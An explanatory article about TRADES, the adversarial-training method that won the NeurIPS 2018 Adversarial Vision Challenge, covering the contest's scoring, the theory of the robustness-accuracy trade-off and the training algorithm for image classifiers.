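# TRADES, the winning defense in the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge

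## What was the Adversarial Vision Challenge, and what did the Petuum-CMU team win?

TRADES is a method for training image classifiers to withstand small, deliberate changes to their inputs. The name stands for "TRadeoff-inspired Adversarial DEfense via Surrogate-loss minimization". A team from the company Petuum and Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) used it to win the robust model track of the Adversarial Vision Challenge, a contest at the 2018 NeurIPS machine learning conference. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, ICML 2019) presents the method and the theory behind it.

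### Adversarial examples, attacks and adversarial training

An image classifier takes the numbers that make up a picture and returns a label, such as "dog". Most classifiers today are neural networks, and most of these can be fooled by an *adversarial example*, an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2018), the proposal for the contest, mentions a bit of noise that changes a network's answer from dog to banana. A person looking at the altered picture would still see a dog.

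To define "slightly", researchers usually fix a *perturbation budget*, written ε, which is the largest change an attacker may make, and they have to say how they measure it. The ℓ2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single number. The two can differ greatly. Suppose a color picture of 64 by 64 pixels is stored as 12,288 numbers, each between 0 and 1. If only one number changes, from 0 to 1, both distances equal 1. If every number changes by 0.01 instead, the ℓ2 distance is about 1.1, but the ℓ∞ distance is only 0.01.

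Attacks also differ in what the attacker can see. A white-box attacker can use the model's internals, particularly its gradients, which measure how a tiny change in each input number would affect the output. A black-box attacker sees only outputs. In a decision-based attack, the most restricted kind of black-box attack, the attacker sees only the final label, not the model's confidence. A black-box attacker can also train a substitute model, run a white-box attack on it, and try the resulting picture on the target. These transfer attacks work surprisingly often, even when the two models have different architectures.

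The most commonly used white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at the original picture, or at a random point close by, and computes the gradient of the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. It then changes every input number by a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If the result is outside the budget, PGD moves it back to the nearest point inside (the "projection"). It then repeats the process from the new picture. Ten or twenty rounds are common, but an attacker may run a thousand.

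An obvious defense is to train on such pictures. PGD adversarial training, which Madry and colleagues published in 2018, does exactly this. At every training step it runs PGD against the current model, and then adjusts the model to give the true label on whatever PGD found. Written as an objective, it is

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} L(f(x'),\,y)\Big]$$

where f is the model, x a training picture, y its true label, x′ the altered picture and L the loss. The inner maximum is the worst loss anywhere within the budget, and PGD approximates it. This was the method to beat in 2018.

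Testing whether a defense works is a separate and difficult problem. Attacks that rely on a model's gradients can fail because those gradients are misleading, which makes the model look more robust than it is. Researchers call this gradient masking. It can arise by accident and go unnoticed until someone tries a different kind of attack.

### How the contest worked

The organizers came from the University of Tübingen, Google Brain, Pennsylvania State University and the Swiss institute EPFL. They argued that a model may seem robust only because the attacks on it are weak, so a real test requires an attack designed against that model. They therefore had models and attacks compete against each other. The challenge had three tracks: robust models, untargeted attacks (any wrong label counts) and targeted attacks (the attacker must produce a particular wrong label). New models faced the five best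 attacks so far, and new attacks faced the five best models.

In a similar contest in 2017, attackers could not query the models. They could only submit generic adversarial examples meant to fool as many models as possible. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2020), a chapter by organizers and winners of the 2018 contest, describes such attacks as much simpler to defend against.

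The pictures came from Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of the ImageNet collection. It has 100,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 classes. It was a compromise between the two standard choices. Full ImageNet would have excluded anyone without a lot of computing power, and the pictures in CIFAR-10 are so small that even people often struggle to recognize them. The organizers collected the test pictures themselves and kept them secret until the contest was over.

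For each test picture, an attack could send the model up to 1,000 pictures it had generated and receive a label for each. According to AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Robust Model Track)*, a defending model had to process a picture within 40 milliseconds on a K80 graphics card. It had to be stateless, so that it couldn't memorize an original and recognize altered copies later. It also had to be deterministic, which left little room for the random padding and resizing that the second-placed defense in the 2017 contest put in front of a network, as *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) records.

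The model score had two steps. For each picture, the organizers ran the five best untargeted attacks against the model and kept the smallest ℓ2 change with which any of the five got a wrong label. Then they took the median of these smallest changes over all the pictures:

$$\text{score}(m) = \operatorname*{median}_{s \in S}\; \min_{a \in A_5}\; \lVert s - \hat{s}_a(s,m) \rVert_2$$

Here S is the set of test pictures, A₅ is the set of five attacks, and ŝₐ(s, m) is the altered version of picture s that attack a found against model m. A higher score is better. Where every attack failed, the organizers entered a conservative upper bound. Research papers usually report robust accuracy, the share of pictures that a model still gets right after any change within a fixed limit ε. The contest set no such limit and instead measured how large a change had to be to fool the model.

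Because the 2018 score used the minimum distance across five attacks, one good attack was enough to give a model a small distance on a picture. In 2017 a defense's score was its average accuracy against all the attacks, so a model with one glaring weakness could still do well if only a few attackers had found it.

Accuracy on unaltered pictures mattered a good deal, although it had no score of its own. If a model already gets a picture wrong, no change is necessary, so the smallest distance is zero. If a model has a natural error of 30%, meaning it misclassifies 30% of unaltered pictures, then 30% of its distances are zero, and the median of all its distances sits at about the 29th percentile for the pictures it gets right. A model with a natural error above 50% would score zero, however robust it was on the remaining pictures.

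The contest ran from July 18 to November 1, 2018, and the organizers announced the results on November 9. For the final round they used 500 secret pictures that had not been used in earlier rounds. Testing every attack against every model would have taken too long. The organizers estimated that 100 attacks, 100 models and only 200 pictures would take up to 925 days on one graphics card, so they held knockout rounds instead. They tested all entries on ten pictures, dropped the worse half, tested the rest on twenty, and so on until ten models and ten attacks remained. They then tested those against each other on the full set.

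### The winning entry and its rivals

Petuum-CMU submitted a combination of three standard networks, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, whose numbers give their layer counts. The team trained each network separately with TRADES, which adds to the ordinary loss a penalty on the difference between the model's outputs for a picture and for an altered copy of it. Each network produces a logit, a raw score not yet converted to a probability, for each of the 200 classes. The team added the three networks' logits for each class, with weights of 0.25 for ResNet-18, 0.25 for ResNet-50 and 0.5 for ResNet-152, and chose the class with the highest total.

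The contest team consisted of Yaodong Yu, Hongyang Zhang, Susu Xu, Hongbao Zhang, Pengtao Xie and Eric Xing. Three of them, Hongyang Zhang, Yu and Xing, also wrote the TRADES paper, together with Jiantao Jiao, Laurent El Ghaoui and Michael Jordan, all at the University of California, Berkeley.

Second place went to Xuefei Ning, Wenshuo Li and Yu Wang of Tsinghua University, who competed as "Wilson". They stayed closer to PGD adversarial training, but mixed two kinds of adversarial examples into every training batch. They made one kind by running PGD on the model being trained. They made the other by following the gradients of three outside networks, stopping as soon as the picture fooled a model they had already trained on PGD examples. Stopping early gave each picture a change about as strong as that picture needed, and when the team did not stop early, the extra examples did not help.

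Wilson also tried mutual adversarial training, which trains one network on altered pictures to match the average output of its partner networks on the clean ones. This resembles the TRADES penalty, except that TRADES makes the comparison within a single network. The team found the technique promising on CIFAR-10, but the gain on Tiny ImageNet was marginal. The final entry combined two ResNet-18 networks and one Inception-V4.

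The third-placed team, "JeromeR", was Jérôme Rony and Luiz Gustavo Hafemann of ÉTS Montréal. They took a ResNeXt-50 pretrained on ImageNet and gave it nine passes of adversarial training on Tiny ImageNet. Their attack, described in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018), looks for the nearest image that the model misclassifies, with the ℓ2 distance capped at 2.0, whereas PGD looks for the highest loss within a fixed distance. Their aim was very close to what the contest measured, and a single network trained this way beat all but two of the ensembles in the field.

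### The result, and how much it can show

Petuum-CMU won first place. Zhang and colleagues report that it beat the runner-up by 11.41% in mean ℓ2 distance, but the official score was a median, so this figure doesn't measure the team's lead on the official score. The mean and the median can even rank models differently. Suppose fooling one model takes changes of size 0, 1, 2, 3 and 9 on five pictures, and fooling another takes 0, 2.2, 2.4, 2.6 and 2.8. The first model has the higher mean (3 against 2), but the second has the higher median (2.4 against 2). The organizers said they preferred the median because a few pictures on which the attacks did very badly can raise the mean a lot.

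On the official leaderboard for attackers, AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Untargeted Attack Track)*, the top five scores are 1.600, 1.639, 2.124, 2.224 and 2.293. Each score is the median distance between the original and altered pictures, measured across pictures and the five best models, and lower is better. If color values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 1.6 spread evenly over a whole picture changes each value by about 0.014, or less than four steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. In examples of the smallest changes that beat the three winning defenses, the organizers could clearly see the changes on a lighthouse and a bus, though not so strongly that a person would mistake the object. The change on a parking meter was hard to see.

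Zhang, Yu and colleagues write on their code page that they placed first out of 1,995 submissions. That is consistent with the organizers' count of well over 3,000 submissions across all three tracks. But the number of submissions is a poor measure of the competition, because a team could submit up to five times a day in each track. The robust model track had 352 participants, or nearly six submissions per participant. The untargeted and targeted attack tracks had 96 and 63 participants, respectively. Petuum-CMU also won the targeted attack track.

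The team's attack came third in the untargeted track. The five best untargeted attacks decided the defenses' scores, so the team's own attack was one of the five used to score its winning model. This couldn't have raised the model's score, because the score takes the smallest change that any attack found, and an extra attack can only lower that or leave it the same. The team could have benefited only if its attack lowered rivals' scores more than its own. That seems unlikely, because the attack took its directions from a ResNet-34 that the team had trained with the same method as its defense, and one would expect the results to transfer at least as well to the team's own ResNets as to other teams' models. Distances for each attack against each defense would settle the question. JeromeR was in the same position, with the first-placed untargeted attack and the third-placed defense.

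The strength of the five attacks matters more, and they were strong by the standards of decision-based attacks in 2018. Brendel and colleagues found that with 1,000 queries they came far closer to the strength of white-box attacks than the first round's baseline attacks had. Behind the leaders, the quality of entries dropped quickly. *Guessing Smart* (2018), by the team that came second in the targeted track, reports that the team also entered a dummy attack in the untargeted track that only guessed at random using smooth noise patterns. It reached the top ten with a median distance of 4.28, though the five attacks that counted did much better.

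After the contest, the organizers also ran four gradient-based attacks with full white-box access to the three winning defenses and two baseline models. One baseline was a plain ResNet-18, and the other was a ResNet-50 trained with adversarial logit pairing, an earlier method that also compares outputs on clean and altered pictures. The winners had beaten these baselines by a wide margin under the contest's own conditions, but with white-box access the improvement carried over only "to a small extent". Much of the winners' advantage therefore depended on the attacker having little information. This kind of robustness is still useful, since attackers of deployed systems often have little information, but it is a weaker property than robustness to every change of a given size.

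Even the black-box advantage can't be credited to TRADES alone, because the three leading entries differed in their architectures, the number of networks they combined and those networks' earlier training, as well as in their loss. Petuum-CMU also enlarged the training set to 550,000 pictures by adding modified copies, a technique called data augmentation. Combining networks probably raised the score by itself. Ning, Li and Wang say that their ensemble mainly improved accuracy on unaltered pictures, and the contest's formula scored a misclassified picture as zero and a correctly classified one as a positive distance. To isolate the effect of the loss function, one would want to train the same three ResNets, with the same augmentation and the same weights, once with TRADES and once with PGD adversarial training, and then run the same five attacks on both. The team published no such ablation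 of its entry. A strong system that used TRADES beat other strong systems, which is decent evidence that the method is competitive but poor evidence of how much it adds.

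## Why would robustness cost accuracy?

Training a classifier to resist attacks usually makes it less accurate on ordinary images. Zhang and colleagues designed TRADES around this tradeoff. Their theory starts by splitting the robust error, the share of inputs that an attacker can get misclassified by changing each one within a fixed limit, into two parts.

### Natural, robust and boundary error

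Take a classifier with only two labels, +1 and −1. It gives each input x a score f(x), and answers +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. If Y is the true label of X, then f(X)Y is positive when the answer is right and negative when it is wrong. A score of exactly zero counts as wrong. The three errors are

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f) = \Pr[f(X)Y \le 0]$$

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f) = \Pr[\text{some } X' \text{ within } \epsilon \text{ of } X \text{ has } f(X')Y \le 0]$$

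$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}(f) = \Pr[f(X)Y > 0, \text{ and some } X' \text{ within } \epsilon \text{ of } X \text{ has } f(X)f(X') \le 0]$$

The last of these, the boundary error, is the chance that the classifier gets X right but changes its answer under some perturbation within the budget. Such an X lies close to the decision boundary, where the score crosses zero.

The natural and boundary errors add up to the robust error. If the classifier already gets X wrong, the attacker needs no change at all (X′ = X will do), so the robust error includes all of the natural error. If the classifier gets X right, then f(X) has the same sign as Y. An altered input whose score disagrees with Y is then the same thing as one whose score disagrees with f(X), and that is the boundary error. So

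$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f) + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}(f) = \mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f)$$

This identity holds for every classifier on every dataset, including datasets where some classifier has no error of either kind, so it doesn't imply that lowering one error raises the other. It even implies that a model with a robust error of 5% has a natural error of at most 5%. A trade-off requires a dataset on which the most accurate classifier and the most robust classifier are different.

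### Two datasets with a provable trade-off

Zhang and colleagues construct a dataset on which the most accurate classifier is not the most robust. Points lie uniformly between 0 and 1, and the true label flips every ε. With ε = 0.1, there are ten strips, alternately negative and positive. The Bayes optimal classifier, which has the lowest natural error possible on the data, labels every unaltered point correctly. But every point is within 0.1 of a neighboring strip, so an attacker who can move points that far can always change the classifier's answer. A classifier that always predicts "positive" is wrong on half the unaltered points, but no attacker can change its answer.

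| | Bayes optimal | Always positive |
|---|---|---|
| Natural error | 0 | 1/2 |
| Boundary error | 1 | 0 |
| Robust error | 1 | 1/2 |

No classifier has a robust error below 1/2 here. Each point in a negative strip can be paired with the positive point 0.1 to its right. The attacker can move both to the spot halfway between them. The classifier assigns only one label to that spot, so it misclassifies at least one point of each pair.

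In this example, when the attacker moves a point into the next strip, the correct label changes too. The robust error still counts the new answer as a mistake, because it uses the label of the original point. Few people would call a photograph an adversarial example if its correct label had changed in the same way.

Zhang and colleagues credit *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) with the first theoretical demonstration of the trade-off. Its example is closer to how image classifiers work. Each input has one strong feature, which matches the label 95% of the time, and many weak ones. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.03 in the direction of the label. One such feature is nearly useless, but the average of all 10,000 gives the right label more than 99% of the time. An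 attacker who can change each feature by 0.06 can shift all the weak ones to an average of 0.03 in the wrong direction, and a classifier that relies on them then fails more than 99% of the time.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with a natural accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ on these data. At 99% natural accuracy, robust accuracy is therefore at most 19%. The 19 comes from inputs whose strong feature points to "positive" while the weak ones point to "negative". Without an attacker, these inputs are the 5% of negatives whose strong feature is misleading. An attacker can produce the same pattern from the 95% of positives whose strong feature is correct. The classifier can't tell the two groups apart, so if it answers "negative", it is right about the natural cases and wrong about the attacked ones, which are 19 times as common. A classifier that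 uses only the strong feature gets 95% natural and robust accuracy. More training data would not help, because the conflict is in the distribution.

### A loss that a network can minimize

The errors above are hard to minimize because they count mistakes. A small change to a network usually leaves the count unchanged, so the gradient doesn't show how to reduce it. Training instead minimizes a surrogate loss φ(f(X)Y), which is large for wrong answers and shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident in the right answer. A simple example is the hinge loss, φ(α) = max(1 − α, 0). The classifier with the lowest surrogate loss may not be the one that makes the fewest mistakes.

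When this can't happen was worked out by Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*; Jordan later co-wrote the TRADES paper. A loss is *classification-calibrated* if, wherever one label is more likely than the other, every score with the wrong sign keeps the expected loss strictly above its minimum. Say an input is positive with probability 0.8. With the hinge loss, the expected loss of a score α is

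$$0.8\max(1-\alpha,0) + 0.2\max(1+\alpha,0)$$

The minimum loss is 0.4, at α = 1. If α cannot be positive, the minimum is 1, at α = 0. The wrong sign therefore raises the loss by at least 0.6. It also raises the error rate by 0.6, from 0.2 to 0.8.

The *ψ-transform* extends this comparison to other losses. Let θ be the extra mistakes from choosing the less likely label, 0.6 in the example. Then ψ(θ) is the smallest extra loss that comes with them, or the largest convex function below that if it isn't convex in θ. For the hinge loss, ψ(θ) = θ. Writing R_φ for the expected surrogate loss and a star for the lowest achievable value, Bartlett and colleagues prove that

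$$\psi\big(\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_{\text{nat}}\big) \le \mathcal{R}_\phi(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_\phi$$

How useful this is depends on the loss. With the hinge loss, coming within 0.02 of the minimum loss guarantees an error rate within 0.02 of the minimum. With the exponential loss, ψ(θ) = 1 − √(1 − θ²), so the same 0.02 gap guarantees only an error rate within about 0.2 of the minimum.

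### The upper bound and its proof

Theorem 3.1 of the TRADES paper extends this to robust error. It covers any score function, any distribution, any λ > 0 and any non-negative calibrated loss with φ(0) ≥ 1:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_{\text{nat}} &= \big(\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_{\text{nat}}\big) + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}(f)\\
&\le \psi^{-1}\big(\mathcal{R}_\phi(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_\phi\big) + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}(f)\\
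&\le \psi^{-1}\big(\mathcal{R}_\phi(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_\phi\big) + \Pr[X \text{ is within } \epsilon \text{ of the boundary}]\\
&\le \psi^{-1}\big(\mathcal{R}_\phi(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_\phi\big) + \mathbb{E}\max_{\|X'-X\|\le\epsilon}\phi\big(f(X')f(X)/\lambda\big)
\end{aligned}$$

The first line is the earlier identity with the lowest achievable natural error subtracted from both sides. The second line applies the result of Bartlett and colleagues.

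The boundary error covers only inputs that the classifier gets right. In the third line, Zhang and colleagues drop that condition and use the chance that any input, correctly classified or not, lies near the boundary. An input that is both misclassified and near the boundary now counts twice, once in each term. But the second term no longer depends on the true label, so one can compute it for unlabeled pictures too.

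The fourth line replaces a yes-or-no question, whether f(X′) and f(X) have opposite signs, with the surrogate loss φ of their product divided by λ. The division doesn't change the sign. This step requires φ to be at least 1 at every negative number, but the theorem assumes this only at zero. That assumption is enough if φ never increases, which is true of all four losses the paper lists.

In the striped example, with the hinge loss and scores of +1 and −1, the bound for the Bayes optimal classifier is 1 + 1/λ, and the true value is 1. For the always-positive classifier with λ = 1, the bound is 1 and the true value is 1/2. So at λ = 1 the bound is twice the true value for both classifiers, but the two bounds are in the correct order.

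### What "tightest possible" means

Zhang and colleagues describe their bound as the tightest possible, uniformly over all distributions and classifiers. They base this on Theorem 3.2, which adds the condition that φ falls to zero for large positive numbers. Pick any value θ between 0 and 1 for the left-hand side, R_rob(f) − R*_nat. Then some distribution, some score function and some λ exist for which the left-hand side equals θ and the bound holds with almost no slack:

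$$\mathcal{R}_\phi(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_\phi \le \psi\Big(\theta - \mathbb{E}\max_{\|X'-X\|\le\epsilon}\phi\big(f(X')f(X)/\lambda\big)\Big) + \xi$$

Here ξ can be arbitrarily small. The theorem shows that a matching case exists for each θ, but it doesn't guarantee a match for a given network on a given dataset.

The matching case in the proof is also rather special. The data consist of two points, "positive" is the better answer at each, and the score function is negative everywhere. The classifier always gives the same answer and, unlike any useful network, has no decision boundary, so its boundary error is zero and its robust error equals its natural error. Because the product f(X′)f(X) is always positive, Zhang and colleagues can bring the robustness term close to zero by choosing a small enough λ. What remains is a statement about natural error that Bartlett and colleagues proved in 2006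 with the same kind of two-point construction. The theorem therefore shows that nobody can improve the accuracy term in general, but its proof is hardly a test of the robustness term, which is the new part.

The robustness term can be tight too, though the evidence is again one hand-picked case. In the striped example, all of the Bayes optimal classifier's error is boundary error, and the bound is 1 + 1/λ, which approaches the true value of 1 as λ grows.

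Zhang and colleagues tested the bound in Theorem 3.1 on a real network in one small experiment. They trained a network to tell the handwritten digits 1 and 3 apart, using the hinge loss, ε = 0.1 and four values of λ. They then estimated both sides of the bound on the test set, using a 20-step PGD attack to approximate the worst case. The two sides differed by 0.0059 to 0.0068, which they call very small. However, the networks' robust accuracy was between 99.34% and 99.43%, so their robust error was only 0.0057 to 0.0066, and the bound was about twice that. The gap was small mainly because the task was easy, and the paper has no such check on a harder one.

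### Are real images like the examples?

The proofs of a trade-off rely on classes that touch or overlap. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* challenges this. Its authors, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), include Hongyang Zhang, the first author of the TRADES paper. They measured how far apart pictures of different classes are in four standard datasets, using the ℓ∞ distance:

| Dataset | Closest test and training pictures of different classes | Closest training pictures of different classes | Usual budget ε |
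|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

Apart from a handful of duplicates and very noisy pictures, images from different classes are all more than twice the perturbation budget apart, which is enough for a perfect classifier to exist. If classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can assign every input to the class with the nearest member. A picture that moves by less than r is less than r from its own class and more than r from any other, so the classifier still labels it correctly, and natural and robust error are both zero.

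Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the separation argument concerns every picture each class could contain, and that they measured only samples. Separation also shows that a perfect classifier exists, but not how to learn it. Building it would require knowing every possible cat picture, and a new cat picture may well be closer to some dog in the training set than to any cat in it.

Yang and colleagues' training results support the same conclusion. On CIFAR-10, a TRADES network classified 98.9% of its training pictures correctly, and about 91% under a 10-step PGD attack. On new pictures, those figures fell to 84.5% and 48.6%. So a network can be accurate and robust on the same pictures, and much of the difficulty lies in generalizing to others. Yang and colleagues tried to improve generalization with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. With a smaller robustness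 weight (β = 1/λ = 3), dropout raised natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.6% to 86.4%, and robust accuracy from 46.6% to 49.0%. An ordinary network reached 93.8% natural accuracy, so dropout closed roughly one point of an eight-point gap. This fits their claim that training methods are at fault, but is far from proving it.

The best reply I know of in this dispute is theoretical. A perfect classifier may exist but be too complicated for any network of practical size.

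Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, construct data that a simple classifier can label accurately but only a very large network can label robustly. They place points on a regular grid in a flat plane, then move each one slightly above or below the plane according to its label. The plane separates the classes, so a linear classifier has no natural error. A robust classifier's decision boundary has to bend around every grid point, so the classifier in effect memorizes an arbitrary list of labels. With ε = 0.1 and ten dimensions, the grid has 5⁹ points, nearly two million, and the number grows exponentially with the dimension. Unless the network also grows exponentially, its robust error stays above a fixed constant.

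By contrast, a network of moderate size can fit any finite, well-separated training set robustly. Together these results match the pattern of high robust accuracy on training pictures and low robust accuracy on new ones, though Li and colleagues offer the link to real networks only as a conjecture. The theorem covers the worst case, and arbitrary labels on a grid are nothing like photographs. Li and colleagues also prove that if the data were known only to be well separated, even ordinary classification could require exponentially large networks. Ordinary networks classify photographs well, so photographs must have some helpful structure, which may also help with robustness.

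### Is the definition at fault?

In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) attribute the trade-off to the way researchers define the robust loss. Suppose a picture is a dog with probability 0.9, and a slightly altered version is a dog with probability 0.7. The usual loss compares the model's output on the altered picture with the original's 0.9, so it penalizes a model that correctly outputs 0.7. The true probabilities therefore don't minimize the loss, and training favors a model that is too smooth. Pang and colleagues instead compare the output with the true probabilities for the altered picture, so the true probabilities do minimize their loss.

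Under this definition, the trade-off in the striped example disappears, because the Bayes optimal classifier is right wherever the attacker moves a point. That seems reasonable for the stripes, but less so for the data of Tsipras and colleagues, where the most accurate classifier would also count as perfectly robust even though tiny changes still flip its answer. For image tests, Pang and colleagues assume that the correct label never changes within the budget, so the old and new ways of counting mistakes agree. That assumption plays much the same role as the separation Yang and colleagues measured.

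The practical gain is modest. Nobody knows the true probabilities for photographs, so Pang and colleagues use an approximation that replaces the usual measure of difference between outputs with squared error. For a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10, this raised natural accuracy from 81.5% to 83.5%. Robust accuracy rose from 49.1% to 49.4% under AutoAttack, the standard test, which is a fixed set of four attacks. At least part of the usual drop in natural accuracy therefore comes from the choice of loss function. Pang and colleagues still expect a trade-off in practice, because training data are finite.

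### Data, and the work of 2025 and 2026

More training data doesn't necessarily stop robustness from lowering accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve natural accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, but ordinary models became more accurate than robust ones as images were added. But *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) argues that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that generalize, and emphasizes the amount of training data. Both can be true if ordinary training needs less data to do well and robust training keeps improving for longer as data is added.

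Recent proofs that robustness unavoidably reduces accuracy still concern simple distributions. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, except in one special case, adversarial training lowers natural accuracy by a constant amount even with infinite data. This is compatible with what Yang and colleagues say about separated classes, because Gaussian classes overlap. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) recounts that Javanmard and colleagues derived limits for linear models that hold for any algorithm. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) builds on the result that adversarially trained classifiers converge to a Bayes optimal one as the perturbation budget shrinks to zero. That result does not establish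 how much accuracy is lost at a budget large enough to be useful.

Experiments keep finding the trade-off. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports it across seven ways of adapting pretrained models and five datasets, with robustness falling as the models fit the new data more closely. Its exact size is harder to measure. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust models with ordinary ones matched by architecture, but 94 of its 184 matches use a substitute for the exact architecture.

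On this evidence, a trade-off is unavoidable for some data whose classes overlap or come within twice the budget of each other, but nobody has shown this for the standard image datasets at their usual budgets. TRADES is useful either way, as long as the networks people can train today face the trade-off, because λ lets people choose how much accuracy to give up for robustness.

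## How does TRADES train a network?

TRADES trains on the sum of two losses. The accuracy term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered picture. The robustness term measures how far an attacker can push the network's prediction away from its own prediction on the unaltered picture. For a network that outputs a probability for each class, the usual form is

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\,\mathrm{CE}(f(X),Y) \;+\; \beta \max_{\|X'-X\|\le\epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(X)\,\|\,f(X')\big)\Big]$$

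CE is the cross-entropy, which for a labeled picture is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the true class. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. For predictions p and q, it is the sum of p·ln(p/q) over the classes, which is zero only when p and q are identical. The weight β equals 1/λ.

The true label Y appears only in the accuracy term, which trains the network to predict Y for the clean picture. The robustness term trains the network to keep its prediction for the altered picture close to its prediction for the clean one. The label therefore affects the prediction for the altered picture only indirectly, unlike in PGD adversarial training.

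### One training step

On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues train on batches of 128 pictures with ε = 0.031. To start the search for an altered version of each picture, the algorithm adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every pixel value. At the clean picture, the two predictions are the same, so the divergence between them is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. Without the noise, the search would never move away from that point. In PGD adversarial training, the loss compares the prediction with a label, so its gradient at the clean picture usually isn't zero.

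The algorithm then repeats the following step K times, with K = 10 and a step size η of 0.007:

$$x' \leftarrow \Pi\Big(x' + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'}\,\mathrm{KL}(f(x)\,\|\,f(x'))\big)\Big)$$

Π is the projection back into the budget. The gradient is tiny near the clean picture, but the step uses only its sign, so even the first step has full size. For example, if the noise has moved a pixel value from 0.500 to 0.501 and the sign is positive every time, the first four steps take the value to 0.508, 0.515, 0.522 and 0.529. The fifth would take it to 0.536, but the projection cuts that back to 0.531.

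Brendel and colleagues' chapter on the contest misprints this step by putting x′ inside the sign function instead of outside. The misprinted formula would darken nearly every pixel by the full 0.031, whatever the gradient was.

Once the search ends, the algorithm holds the altered pictures fixed, computes the gradient of the whole loss with respect to the network's weights, and updates the weights. The gradient passes through the predictions for both the clean and the altered pictures, so the update can reduce the robustness term by moving either prediction toward the other.

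Most of the computation goes into the search, because each of the ten steps requires a forward and a backward pass through the network. Zhang and colleagues say that adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training.

### A worked example

Suppose there are two classes and the true class is class 1. The network gives the clean picture probabilities of (0.8, 0.2), and the search finds an altered picture with (0.4, 0.6). The accuracy term is −ln 0.8, or about 0.223. The robustness term is

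$$0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.4} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.6} \approx 0.335$$

The table adds two other cases, and assumes for simplicity that PGD adversarial training finds the same altered picture.

| Clean prediction | Altered prediction | Accuracy term | Robustness term | TRADES, β = 1 | TRADES, β = 6 | PGD adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.223 | 0.335 | 0.558 | 2.23 | 0.916 |
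| (0.1, 0.9) | (0.1, 0.9) | 2.303 | 0 | 2.303 | 2.30 | 2.303 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.511 | 1.204 | 3.76 | 2.303 |

In the second row, the network's prediction is wrong, but no change to the input within the budget alters it. The robustness term is therefore zero, and β has no effect on the loss.

In the third row, the network has improved on the clean picture but not on the altered one. With β = 1, this improvement reduces the loss from 2.30 to 1.20. With β = 6, it raises the loss to 3.76, so the loss is lower if the network stays wrong on the clean picture, unless it can correct the nearby pictures too. This is one way a large β can reduce natural accuracy. PGD adversarial training gives the second and third rows the same loss, because it uses only the altered picture.

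### Where the algorithm departs from the theorem

The training loss differs from the bound in Theorem 3.1 in five ways. One is that the theorem covers only two classes, and Zhang and colleagues call the extension to more classes a heuristic.

The bound applies the function ψ⁻¹ to the excess loss, but the algorithm omits ψ⁻¹. Zhang and colleagues say they omitted it for simplicity and rely on λ to approximate its effect. The omission makes no difference for the hinge loss. With the logistic loss, the two-class version of cross-entropy, an excess loss of 0.02 (in base-2 logarithms) guarantees that the error rate is within about 0.17 of the minimum, and an excess loss of 0.0002 guarantees that it is within about 0.017. The guaranteed gap is about 8 times the excess loss in the first case and 83 times in the second, so no single λ can replace ψ⁻¹.

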